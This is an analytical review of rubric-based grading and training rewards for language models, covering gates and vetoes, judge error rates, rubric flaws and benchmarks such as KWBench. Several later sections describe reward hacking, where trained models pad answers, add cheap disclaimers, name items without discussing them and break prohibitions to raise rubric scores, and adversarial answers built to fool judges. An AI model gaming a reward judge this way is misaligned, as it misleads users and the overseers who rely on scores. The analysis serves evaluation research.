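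Separate calls help more clearly when the material is long. In RuVerBench, putting several criteria into one call had small and mixed effects on research reports. On coding records, every model that Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by more than ten points. With several criteria in one call, the judge has to search for several kinds of evidence at once, and the evidence for a single criterion may be scattered over tens of thousands of tokens. The nine sets in the decision-model study consist mostly of short texts, which may be why the choice of mode mattered so little there.

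In the same study, separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only about 1.8 times as much for two of the three judges. The cost rose less than the number of requests mainly because a judge reasons about each criterion whether the criteria are checked separately or together.

### What separation removes and what it leaves

Making separate calls and computing the verdict in code are safeguards that a developer can use independently. Of the two, only computing the verdict in code prevents the soft-constraint fallacy in the strict sense, and it does so even if the judge reports all its findings in one call. Given the evidence on short texts, one call with the verdict computed in code may often be enough, and it costs less than separate calls.

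Separate calls help at an earlier step by reducing the halo effect, which they roughly halved for the cheaper judges in Sunkavalli's essay study. They can't remove it entirely, because the judge still reads the whole answer, including its headings and confident explanation, each time it checks a criterion. The hidden-instructions case shows that an answer's merits can affect even an isolated check.

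When a formula computes the verdict, the judge may make the trade in its finding instead. A judge that once wrote "fails the requirement, but explains it better" might decide that the answer more or less meets the requirement when asked about that alone. The formula would then pass the answer, and the record would not show the trade. A developer could test for this by improving the explanation while keeping the violation fixed, then checking whether the finding changes.

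The judge also still makes ordinary mistakes, and repeating the check removes only some of them. Peng and colleagues found that taking the majority of three to five answers from the same judge captured most of the available gain, because voting can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. A second judge from another company may help more. In RuVerBench, the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16 percent on research reports and 21 percent on coding. The 96 percent in the decision-model study is much higher, but it covers only one model's most confident errors, mostly on matters of degree. When two different judges disagree on a clear factual requirement, that is a reasonable signal that a person should look at the answer.

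Checking hard requirements this carefully is worth the effort because, when an answer must meet every one to pass, a single wrong finding can reject an excellent answer or let a dangerous one through. If the score were instead a sum of fifteen equally weighted criteria, the same mistake would change it by only a fifteenth of the total.

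## Gates and vetoes that let a failed requirement decide the score

Developers who use a gate accept that risk to get a firm rule that nothing else in the answer can make up for a failure the judge has recorded. A benchmark and a training method, both from 2026, show two ways to write this rule.

### Zero for one failed item out of five

In *KWBench*, Ankit Maloo tests whether models recognize what a professional problem is really about. In one task, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline. A weak answer calculates whether the price is fair, while a good one addresses why the buyer is in such a hurry.

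On each of the 223 tasks, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, checks the five mandatory, five good-to-have and five ideal criteria one at a time. If g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that the answer meets, its score is

0, if any mandatory criterion fails

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i, otherwise

The table applies this rule to three invented answers. The last column shows each score without the gate, with the 0.40 awarded in proportion to the mandatory criteria met.

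| Answer | Mandatory | Good-to-have | Ideal | Score with gate | Score without gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound but plain | 5/5 | 1/5 | 0/5 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Sound and thorough | 5/5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Polished, with one mandatory failure | 4/5 | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 0.87 |

Without the gate, the answer with the mandatory failure comes first.

Maloo's main example is a performance improvement plan, which sets goals that an employee must meet to keep a job. The employee is a senior engineer who has driven colleagues away and once sued a former employer for wrongful termination. Under the mandatory criteria, each goal must depend only on the engineer's own work, have a clear pass or fail, and not rely on peer reviews. Maloo argues for a gate because the engineer's lawyer needs only one weak goal to attack the whole plan, so four good goals can't make up for a weak one. All 16 models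 tested scored zero on this task.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the benchmark, passing the gate on 61 of 219 tasks (27.9 percent). GPT-5.4 passed on 47 of 223 (21.1 percent). On the tasks they failed, Claude Opus 4.6 still met about 60 percent of the good-to-have criteria and GPT-5.4 about 55 percent. A gate can remove that much credit, though newer models may do better.

*KWBench* includes no run without the gate. It only estimates that, without the gate, answers to the engineer task would have scored 40 to 60 percent from the good-to-have and ideal criteria. That estimate seems high, because an answer would need two thirds of the 0.60 available from those criteria to reach 0.40, and failing answers typically met about half of those criteria.

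If failing answers kept only their good-to-have credit, a rough calculation from the published averages puts Opus's mean score for the whole benchmark at about 38 percent instead of 22.6, and GPT-5.4's at about 33 instead of 17.7. Both gain about 15 points, so the gap between them stays about the same. For these two models, at least, the gate mostly changes what a score means and has little effect on which model leads.

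Maloo also argues that a noisy gate would make the scores of passing answers vary widely, whereas the averages for the top 12 models all lie between 71.7 and 84.1 percent. But a judge that wrongly failed a random fifth of good answers would not change the average score of the good answers that passed. The formula also narrows the range by giving every passing answer 0.40. The models earned between 53 and 74 percent of the remaining 0.60.

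### A gate that tolerates one partial failure

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a gate to train a model that answers questions about images. They divide each rubric into essential and additional criteria. Each criterion has a weight w and receives a score s from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means partly met. The reward is

R = m × f × (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)

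The content gate m is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise it is 1. The format gate f is 0 if the answer has problems such as getting stuck repeating itself or mixing languages.

Suppose a rubric for a cake recipe has two essential criteria, no nuts (weight 0.4) and a complete method (0.3), and two additional ones, reasons for each step (0.2) and clear headings (0.1).

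| Recipe | No nuts | Complete method | Reasons | Headings | Weighted sum | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe but plain | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Flaked almonds on top, otherwise perfect | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flaked almonds on top, incomplete method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Ground almonds in the batter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0 |

If the judge decides that the second recipe "partly" avoids nuts, it beats the safe one. The rule allows one partial failure on an essential criterion, which additional merits can then outweigh. A developer who wants a true veto should therefore score the requirement as yes or no.

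This gate also depends on the other answers in the group. During training, the model writes eight answers to each question, and Yu and colleagues rescale the scores on each criterion within that group before applying the gate. Suppose a criterion measures how closely a transcription matches the original text, the threshold for rescaling is 0.5, and the answers score between 0.91 and 0.99. Rescaling stretches these scores to run from 0.5 to 1. An answer that scores 0.91 on two such essential criteria has two partial failures and gets zero. If all eight answers had scored 0.91 on both criteria, they would all have received full marks on both. Rescaling within a group can work in training, where the method compares those answers with each other, but it would be a poor way to judge whether a single answer is acceptable.

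Yu and colleagues compared their method with training that rewards only a checkable final answer. The figures are average scores over 15 benchmarks. The original model averaged 73.5.

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric reward with gates |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are modest and uneven. With DeepVision, the rubric reward did better on nine benchmarks and worse on six. For both methods, Yu and colleagues chose the saved version of the model with the highest average on these same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates all the scores.

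The new method also introduced the rubrics, the rescaling and a specially trained judge, and Yu and colleagues report no run with only the gate removed. Their results therefore show that a gated reward can work in training, but not that the gate caused the improvement.

### What a wrong finding costs

If a judge wrongly fails each of five mandatory items 5 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gives zero to about 23 percent of fully compliant answers (1 − 0.95⁵). The share would be only 5 percent if the errors always fell on the same answers, and 25 percent if no answer had more than one error. An error rate of 5 percent per item is realistic, since the best judge in the study by Peng and colleagues had about that rate on research reports.

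Yu and colleagues trained a judge that was right on 95.0 percent of individual criteria, but because errors accumulate, it got every criterion right on only 87.3 percent of answers, which had about three criteria each. Independent errors would give roughly 85 percent, so the judge's errors fell on the same answers only slightly more often than chance would predict. The reference labels came from several strong models, not from people.

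*KWBench* doesn't report its judge's error rate. If the judge wrongly failed 5 percent of items and never missed a violation, Opus's true pass rate would be about 36 percent instead of 27.9. Opus and GPT-5.4 both passed only 31.7 percent of the tasks that at least one of them passed, which Maloo takes as evidence that the models recognize different kinds of problem. But if two models gave compliant answers on exactly the same tasks, independent judge errors at this rate would reduce their overlap to about 63 percent. Judge error could therefore explain some of the difference between the models, but probably not all of it.

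The judge may also be too lenient, since its instructions are to pass an answer that addresses a criterion's substance "even if imperfectly". Leniency should reduce wrongful failures but let more violations through. If a judge misses one violation in ten, an answer with a single violation passes a five-item gate about 8 percent of the time, because the judge must miss the violation and also wrongly fail none of the other four items.

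To test for such misses, Yu and colleagues wrote answers meant to earn undeserved credit. Their judge's false-positive rate was 5.6 percent on plausible wrong answers, 11.5 percent on answers that never reached a conclusion, and 18.0 percent on answers designed to fool it.

One question asked which part of a power plant uses coal and water to make steam. The answer described a "main heat exchange vessel" but never named the boiler. An LLM judge noted that the word was missing, then gave full credit because the description matched a boiler's function. The judge excused the failure while assessing that single requirement, so a gate relying on its finding would have received a pass.

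Yu and colleagues avoid this where they can by having the model only extract the stated answer. A program then compares that answer with a reference the model can't see. In the boiler case, the model extracted nothing, and the program gave zero. The program lowered the false-positive rate from 15.1 to 11.5 percent on inconclusive answers and from 21.2 to 18.0 percent on deceptive ones, so most of the false positives remained.

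### Repeated checks, human review and fewer gates

Repeating a check can reduce one kind of error, but some ways of combining the results increase the other kind. The table assumes that a single check wrongly fails a satisfied item 5 percent of the time and misses a violation 10 percent of the time, and that all errors are independent.

| When an item counts as failed | Compliant answers given zero, five gates | Violations missed, per item |
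|---|---|---|
| One check fails it | 22.6% | 10% |
| At least two of three checks fail it | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| Both of two checks fail it | 1.2% | 19% |
| Either of two checks fails it | 40.1% | 1% |

Taking the majority of three verdicts from the same judge looks best, though the judge repeats some of its mistakes. If half of its wrongful failures recur every time, the majority would still give zero to about 13 percent of compliant answers.

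If a missed violation could hurt someone, it makes sense to count an item as failed when either check fails it, and have a person review the result. Reviewers can start with answers that failed exactly one item. With five items, each checked once, and independent errors, these make up about 90 percent of the compliant answers that wrongly scored zero. Reviewers should also look at a sample of the answers that passed, because a violation that every check missed won't appear in the findings. Reviewers make mistakes too, so a second one may be worthwhile when the stakes are high.

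The simplest way to reduce wrongful rejections is to use fewer gates. At a 5 percent error rate per gate, two gates wrongly reject about 10 percent of compliant answers, three reject 14 percent and ten reject 40 percent. To keep wrongful rejections below 5 percent, the judge's error rate per gate has to be about 1 percent with five gates and 0.5 percent with ten. Requirements that a program can check exactly add almost no wrongful rejections.

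### When the item doesn't deserve to be hard

Even a perfect judge will reject good answers if the rubric's author makes the wrong criterion mandatory. Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each rubric item was, for both human-written and model-written items. A second five-point scale measures rigidity, or how little variation an item allows.

| | Human-written | Model-written |
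|---|---|---|
| Items rated | 574 | 732 |
| Lowest necessity rating | 10.1% | 17.9% |
| Highest rigidity rating | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| High rigidity, low necessity | 8.4% | 13.7% |
| Correlation of rigidity and necessity | 0.306 | 0.133 |

In the human rubrics, strict items were somewhat more likely to be necessary ones. In the model-written rubrics, this link was much weaker.

These rates become serious when every item is a gate. If unnecessary rigid items were spread at random, about 52 percent of five-item model-written rubrics would contain at least one, as would 36 percent of human-written ones. The estimates rely on only one model's ratings, but a developer still shouldn't turn a generated checklist into a list of vetoes without reviewing it.

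A gate can give the better answer zero if its criteria are wrong. When a user requested Java code that converts every SQL query to MongoDB, a model-written rubric required particular software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned and was written as if "all cases" were achievable. Using that rubric, the judge rejected an answer that explained why this was impossible and offered a converter for a limited subset. The human rubric required this honesty, but a gate on the model's criteria would have given the answer zero.

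Expert rubrics can be too narrow as well. In another *KWBench* task, a short seller, an investor who profits if a company's share price falls, publishes a damaging report about the company. The mandatory criteria require the response to avoid a point-by-point rebuttal, because the short seller has prepared for one, and to propose an aggressive financial move such as a share buyback. A response that avoids the rebuttal but recommends keeping the cash scores zero, although keeping it could be sensible for some companies. The rubric for the difficult engineer makes explaining the litigation risk a hard requirement, although the manager asked only for the goals. A model could write five legally sound goals and still score zero for leaving out the explanation.

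*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes nine ways a rubric can fail. The paper doesn't study gates, but the effect of a gate on each problem follows from how the score is calculated.

| Problem with the rubric | Effect in a weighted sum | Effect in a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid, or measures the wrong thing (misaligned) | Good answers lose some points | Good answers score zero |
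| Subjective, or gives no way to verify a fact | Some points are unreliable | The whole score is unreliable |
| Several requirements in one item | Partial success earns none of the item's points | Partial success scores zero |
| Missing criterion | The failure costs nothing | The failure costs nothing |
| Easy to satisfy superficially (hackable) | Weak answers gain points | Weak answers pass |
| Redundant items | One failure costs points twice | No extra penalty, but another chance for judge error |
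| Badly chosen weights | A core failure may cost little | A core failure scores zero |

A gate therefore corrects for badly chosen weights but makes several other problems worse. Weights are often badly chosen. Aich and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play five experts for each of 60 human-written rubrics and vote on which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where they could compare the weights with the votes, the panel tended to rate the more heavily weighted criteria as less essential. The panel was simulated, so the expert who wrote the rubric may have been right in some of these cases.

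They also calculated how much of its score an answer keeps if it fails only the lowest-weighted criterion that most of the panel called essential. The average was 95 percent, so strengths elsewhere could easily make up for failing such a requirement.

Making every essential criterion a gate would go too far. The criteria that most of the panel called essential carried 83.5 percent of the total weight on average. If all of them were gates, an answer would have to meet every one, and so most of the typical rubric, to pass. "Essential" here means that a criterion belongs in the rubric, and an answer can fail such a criterion and still have value.

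### Partial credit

Gates also discard information. An answer that fails one mandatory criterion gets the same zero as an answer that fails all five, although the first may need only a small correction. No model passed 107 of the 223 *KWBench* tasks, so the scores on almost half the benchmark don't distinguish between the models. In training, Yu and colleagues' method compares each answer's reward with the group average, so the model learns nothing from a question if every answer in the group scores zero.

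Maloo replies that partial credit can mislead when a single mistake ruins the product. This is convincing when someone is deciding whether to use the answer as it stands, but less so when they will revise it or want to know whether a new model is making progress.

A developer can report the gate and the soft score separately to show both whether an answer is usable and what needs fixing. From "Failed on nuts, 100 percent on everything else", a cook knows not to serve the cake and the recipe writer knows what to change. If the developer needs to rank answers, lexicographic order or a score like ReVeR's places every answer with a violation below the fully compliant ones without treating all failures as equal.

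### Do experts judge better without a rubric?

A more basic objection is that rubric scores may be a poor measure of quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practicing lawyers and 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three intended levels of quality, using prompts that varied traits such as depth, precision and clarity. The lawyers scored some answers against expert rubrics and compared others in pairs. Yang and colleagues then measured how well each method recovered the intended order.

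| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer preferred or scored higher | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation per task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The correlations exaggerate the difference for a single judgment because they combine many lawyers' judgments and rank only three quality levels per task. The difference of about 13 points in the first row is easier to interpret. On individual rubric criteria, about three quarters of the comparisons between quality levels were ties, so the rubrics often did not distinguish the levels.

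However, the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3 percent of the pairs. In a follow-up with 300 comparisons, Yang and colleagues replaced the weaker answer with a new version longer than the excellent one. The lawyers' preference for the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, averaging the two figures removes the effect of length and leaves a preference of 57 percent, 7 points above chance. Some of the extra length may reflect useful detail, so preferring longer answers isn't necessarily a bias. Still, the result is a serious reason to doubt that pairwise comparison is much better at detecting quality.

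The study also doesn't test gates. Its rubrics add points for merits and subtract them for faults, and Yang and colleagues didn't design any of the answers to break a hard requirement. The lawyers ranked answers on soft qualities, where a gate doesn't help. One reasonable way to combine the methods is to use a gate to remove answers that fail a hard requirement and then ask experts to compare the rest.

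When GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics, the better answers earned more positive points, but deductions canceled out the advantage. Ignoring the deductions made its scores match the intended order much better. Ignoring them made little difference to the lawyers' scores, so the problem may lie in how the model applied the penalties. If those deductions had been vetoes, they could have eliminated many of the best answers.

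### A test for making a criterion a gate

A rubric writer can start by imagining an excellent answer that fails only the criterion in question. If anyone could reasonably use that answer unchanged, the criterion should carry weight but not act as a gate. It helps to have several experts look for such an answer independently, and to make the criterion a gate only if none of them finds one. The simulated panels show that a simple majority is too low a threshold.

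The next step is to measure the judge on answers that are known to meet or violate the criterion. Let p be the share of answers that violate it, d the share of those violations that the judge detects, and e the share of compliant answers that it wrongly fails. Let H be the harm from accepting a violation and L the loss from rejecting a good answer. If violating answers would otherwise be accepted, the gate does more good than harm when

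p × d × H > (1 − p) × e × L

Suppose the judge detects 90 percent of violations and wrongly fails 5 percent of compliant answers. If 5 percent of answers contain a violation, the gate is worthwhile when accepting a violation is at least slightly worse than rejecting a compliant answer. If only 1 percent of answers contain a violation, accepting one has to be about 5.5 times as bad, because most of the answers the gate rejects will be compliant.

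The nut requirement easily passes both parts of the test, since the harm could be a severe allergic reaction and the loss is one cake recipe. The share buyback fails the first part, because a company could respond well without one. Whether a 200-word limit should be a gate depends on the use. If an application form cuts off everything after the 200th word, the limit should probably be a gate, and a program can check it with almost no errors. If the user only wanted a short answer, going one word over should lower the score very little.

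## What happens when a tradeable score is used as a training reward

A scoring rule that favors bad answers does more damage in training than in grading, because the model learns to write more of them. In training with rubric rewards, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a judge checks them against a rubric. A formula turns the judge's findings into a reward for each answer, and the training algorithm makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The formula is usually a weighted sum, the compensatory rule that Yu and colleagues limited with gates.

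Suppose a model starts out writing the plain nut-free cake recipe and the polished almond one equally often, and the judge marks every criterion correctly. With equal weights, the rewards are 0.6 and 0.8. Many developers add a penalty for drifting from the original model. The ideal result of such training has a known form, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use in their analysis:

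new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. At β = 0.1 the almond recipe ends up about 7 times as likely as the safe one, and at β = 0.05 about 55 times as likely. A more accurate judge wouldn't help, because this judge made no mistakes and the trade comes from the scoring formula.

Zhang and colleagues also show that errors in ranking the highest-scoring answers do the most harm, because the exponential shifts most of the probability toward those answers. A polished answer that fails one hard requirement can easily be among them.

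### Why cheap criteria win

Under a weighted sum, meeting a criterion adds its share of the total weight to the score, however hard the criterion is to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives a medical example. If a correct decision about how urgently someone needs care has the same weight as a reminder to stay hydrated, both earn the same reward. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often can't manage, while the reminder takes one sentence, so maximizing the reward doesn't favor the decision. This argument about incentives doesn't prove that training will lead a model to the easy points.

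The study tested the argument by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts whose rubrics usually have 20 to 30 criteria. It then measured the model's rubric coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Rubric coverage is the score on each conversation's detailed criteria, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

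After training, the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Appropriateness also fell in an 8-billion-parameter version, from 62.5 to 29.5. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained 4-billion-parameter model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One of these is meant to rule out referrals so wordy or indirect that they distract the user from seeking care.

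DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the judge behind these figures, agrees with physicians almost as well as they agree with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's agreement measure), but no physician assessed the trained models. The size of the fall also depends on the judge. When Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the judge used in training, scored the answers, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. The direction is more certain, because two judges from different families compared medical answers without any rubric and both preferred the untrained model, one in 66 percent of the pairs it decided and the other in 94 percent.

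### What the reward pays for before training

The study also tested for the incentive directly by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. The table includes three alternatives to the weighted sum: grouping the original criteria so that all the criteria in a group must be met, the study's own method, ProRubric, and having the judge give a single score for the whole checklist.

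| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Original criteria, grouped | ProRubric | Single holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 | −1.7 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase, same meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

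Under the weighted sum, an answer gains 7.3 points by naming something it doesn't discuss and loses less than one point by omitting its most important recommendation. If the two effects add up, an answer with both edits scores about 6 points higher than the original. The other rewards give much less credit for naming things, and two of them penalize the needless test.

None of the four lowers the score much when the key advice is removed, though. The untrained model's answers may already have failed most of the groups, so their scores could not fall much further. Either way, this test gives no evidence that the alternatives treat the key advice as binding.

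### Ruling out length, weights, judge and data

The trained model's answers averaged 11,700 characters, almost four times the original length, so verbosity is an obvious possible cause of the 28.1-point loss in appropriateness. The study therefore repeated the training with half the response limit. It also tried other weights and other ways of combining the criteria. The last column shows how much of the loss each change recovered.

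| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 | 4% |
| Weighted sum, critical items tripled | 32.0 | 25.3 | none |
| Original criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 | 32% |
| Single holistic score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 38% |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 38% |

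Answers that were 42 percent shorter were hardly more appropriate. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, dropping duplicates and formatting items, and penalizing needless tests didn't help either. If a 30-item rubric started with equal weights, tripling one item's weight would still give it less than a tenth of the total, far short of the half it would need.

Penalizing drift from the original model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but only when the penalty was so strong that the model could learn little, and coverage was 28.4. A judge from a third model family, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked eleven of the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. It placed all the alternatives well above the weighted sum, but ProRubric slightly below both the grouped criteria and the holistic score.

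To test whether the data did harm, the study trained a model to imitate answers from the collection that supplied the medical prompts. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, so the data did no harm in that form. This comparison changes more than the formula, however, because the model copied answers that had already been selected by rubric score as the best of six for each prompt. Imitation matched ProRubric on coverage and beat it by almost 30 points on appropriateness, but it lowered the score on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric barely lowered it.

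The effect also varied by subject. On a common set of four criteria, models trained with the weighted sum lost 28.9 points of appropriateness in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but gained 16.0 in writing. Science rubrics often require a derivation, which a model can't fake by naming a term. Of 300 edits that tried this, 195 left the science reward unchanged. Unrequested but relevant material still earned points in science. The study has no firm explanation for the gain in writing.

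### Criteria that must hold together

ProRubric sorts a checklist into two to five dimensions that follow the stages of a clinical decision. For each criterion, let qᵢ be 1 if the answer complies, either by including something good or by avoiding something bad, and 0 if it doesn't. Dimension k has a score and a weight:

sₖ = product of the qᵢ in the dimension

Wₖ = sum of the absolute weights in the dimension

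The reward is the weighted sum over dimensions:

R = (W₁s₁ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

If the criteria are independent, a small increase in the probability of meeting criterion i now raises the expected reward at a rate of Wₖ / (W₁ + … + W_K) times the product of the probabilities of meeting the other criteria in its dimension. If there are two others and the model meets each 90 percent of the time, that product is 0.81. If it meets each only 20 percent of the time, the product is 0.04, so improving on one easy criterion alone adds almost nothing to the expected reward.

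Multiplying the scores for the listed criteria can't penalize a fault that none of them covers. ProRubric therefore adds a failure clause to each dimension, which cancels the dimension's credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points.

One prompt comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four dimensions: recognizing the emergency (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails to recognize the emergency but passes everything else scores 174/233, or about 0.75, while one that only recognizes the emergency scores about 0.25. ProRubric therefore doesn't work as a gate on the whole answer, because it limits trading within each dimension but still allows it between dimensions.

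It can also be too strict within a dimension. An answer that sends this person to the hospital still fails the emergency dimension if it leaves out the advice not to eat or drink.

Trading between dimensions helps explain why appropriateness stayed at 36.8, well below the untrained model's 54.1. Extra material still earned reward, and answers averaged 9,800 characters. Merging everything into a single dimension hardly changed appropriateness (36.9), but in about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer received the same reward, so the model had nothing to learn from those groups. Coverage also fell to 33.5.

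A version that gave partial credit within each dimension scored 36.3, so the strictness of the product may not matter much. The judge also applies the product itself, reading a description of each dimension and returning one verdict, so it could still discount a failure before any code processes the result. None of the variants computed the product from separate findings.

### What this means for holistic judging

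The single holistic score did as well as ProRubric, although it used the original checklist without groups or failure clauses. With the larger model, it reached 47.6, compared with 45.8 for ProRubric and 29.5 for the weighted sum.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already compared these approaches in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In *explicit aggregation*, the reward is a weighted sum of separate checks, while in *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score from 1 to 10. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and found that implicit aggregation was the strongest overall, while explicit aggregation offered more control but could "be brittle". GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so part of the advantage may be specific to that judge.

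Their formula also doesn't enforce their own definition of an essential item. According to the prompt for writing medical rubrics, a response without one "is invalid". But the formula adds up weights of 1.0 for an essential item, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one, so meeting one important and one optional item makes up for missing an essential one.

Importance labels didn't help in their tests either. Rubrics without the labels gave a HealthBench score of 38.8 percent, compared with 37.2 percent for complete rubrics and 34.9 percent for rubrics with essential items only. But HealthBench also adds up points, so it gives little credit for protecting an essential requirement.

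These findings are evidence against the idea that replacing holistic judging with separate checks solves the problem. A judge that scores the whole answer can mark it down for a buried referral or too much irrelevant advice, while a sum of separate checks can do so only if a criterion covers the fault. A holistic judge that commits the soft-constraint fallacy on some answers may still provide a better training reward than a formula that trades away hard requirements whenever the weights allow it.

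Neither study shows that a holistic judge enforces hard requirements. Gunjal and colleagues prompt the judge to consider all the items together and to lower the score of a response that violates "multiple rubrics", so the judge could reasonably treat one violation as acceptable. In science, the holistic score recovered at most 3.2 points of the lost appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5.

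Moving the verdict into code can therefore make matters worse if the code uses a weighted sum, because training can exploit a predictable trade. Neither study trained a model against a gate that applies to the whole answer and is computed from separate findings, which would be the most relevant comparison here.

### Rewards for including things

Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to classify 12,956 medical rubric items by what they require. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, while absence-based criteria require it to be free of something, such as false statements or invented details.

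Presence-based items carried 90.2 percent of the weight and absence-based items 8.6 percent. On a rubric with that mix, an answer that satisfied every presence-based item could score about 90 percent even if it broke every prohibition and failed every correctness check. The table shows how often answers satisfied each type of item before and after training with GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly accurate judge.

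| Type of item | Share of weight | Before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All presence-based | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +14.9 |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +34.9 |
| All absence-based | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −2.0 |
| Correctness checks | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +2.9 |
| Prohibitions | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −6.3 |

Disclaimers improved most, as we would expect if training favors points that are easy to earn. Correctness improved slightly, but the model broke more prohibitions. Answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more false claims. Among answers to the same prompt, those that satisfied more presence-based items tended to be longer, while the number of absence-based items satisfied had no clear link with length.

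Three frontier models then compared the trained and untrained versions. They chose the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but chose the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 2.91 lower for conciseness and 1.02 lower overall.

The rubric-free prompt told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. These instructions may have increased the preference for the untrained model, though they seem a sensible standard for medical advice. The pattern was weaker with HealthBench's criteria, which give 22.5 percent of the weight to absence-based items, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24.

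Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between presence-based criteria and worse answers as correlational. They didn't change the mix of criteria and retrain, and they trained each model only once. They attribute the worse answers to rubrics that leave out important faults, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes them to the summed score.

An experiment in the latter suggests that both matter. It added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. The criterion had the weight of an average ProRubric dimension, or a fifth of the new total when there are four dimensions. Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as large a gain as grouping the original criteria produced, with no loss of coverage. With the same addition, appropriateness rose to 43.1 under ProRubric and 44.1 under the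 holistic score. Some improvement was likely because the new criterion closely resembles the physicians' test, but the result shows that a missing requirement can lower appropriateness about as much as a poor formula.

### When the checks are wrong too

Real judges make mistakes in addition to the trade-offs built into the scoring formula. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by the growing gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge. This gap reveals the training judge's mistakes, but if both judges apply the same rubric and formula correctly, their scores will agree even when the formula lets other points make up for a failed hard requirement.

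Weak judges make the gap much larger. Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical criteria that the training judge marked as newly satisfied and measured the weighted share that all three frontier models rejected. That share rose from 39 to 65 percent during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with GPT-OSS-120B. Common errors were accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, inferring something the answer never stated, and accepting a related idea in place of the required one.

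Inaccurate checks also change how much a criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score when answers meet it minus its average score when they don't. The criterion's effective weight is its official weight times this gain. If a judge giving yes/no verdicts passes 95 percent of compliant answers and 50 percent of violations, the gain is 0.45, so a requirement with an official weight of 2 works on average like one with a weight of 0.9. A hard requirement that is difficult to check therefore loses influence even if its official weight is high.

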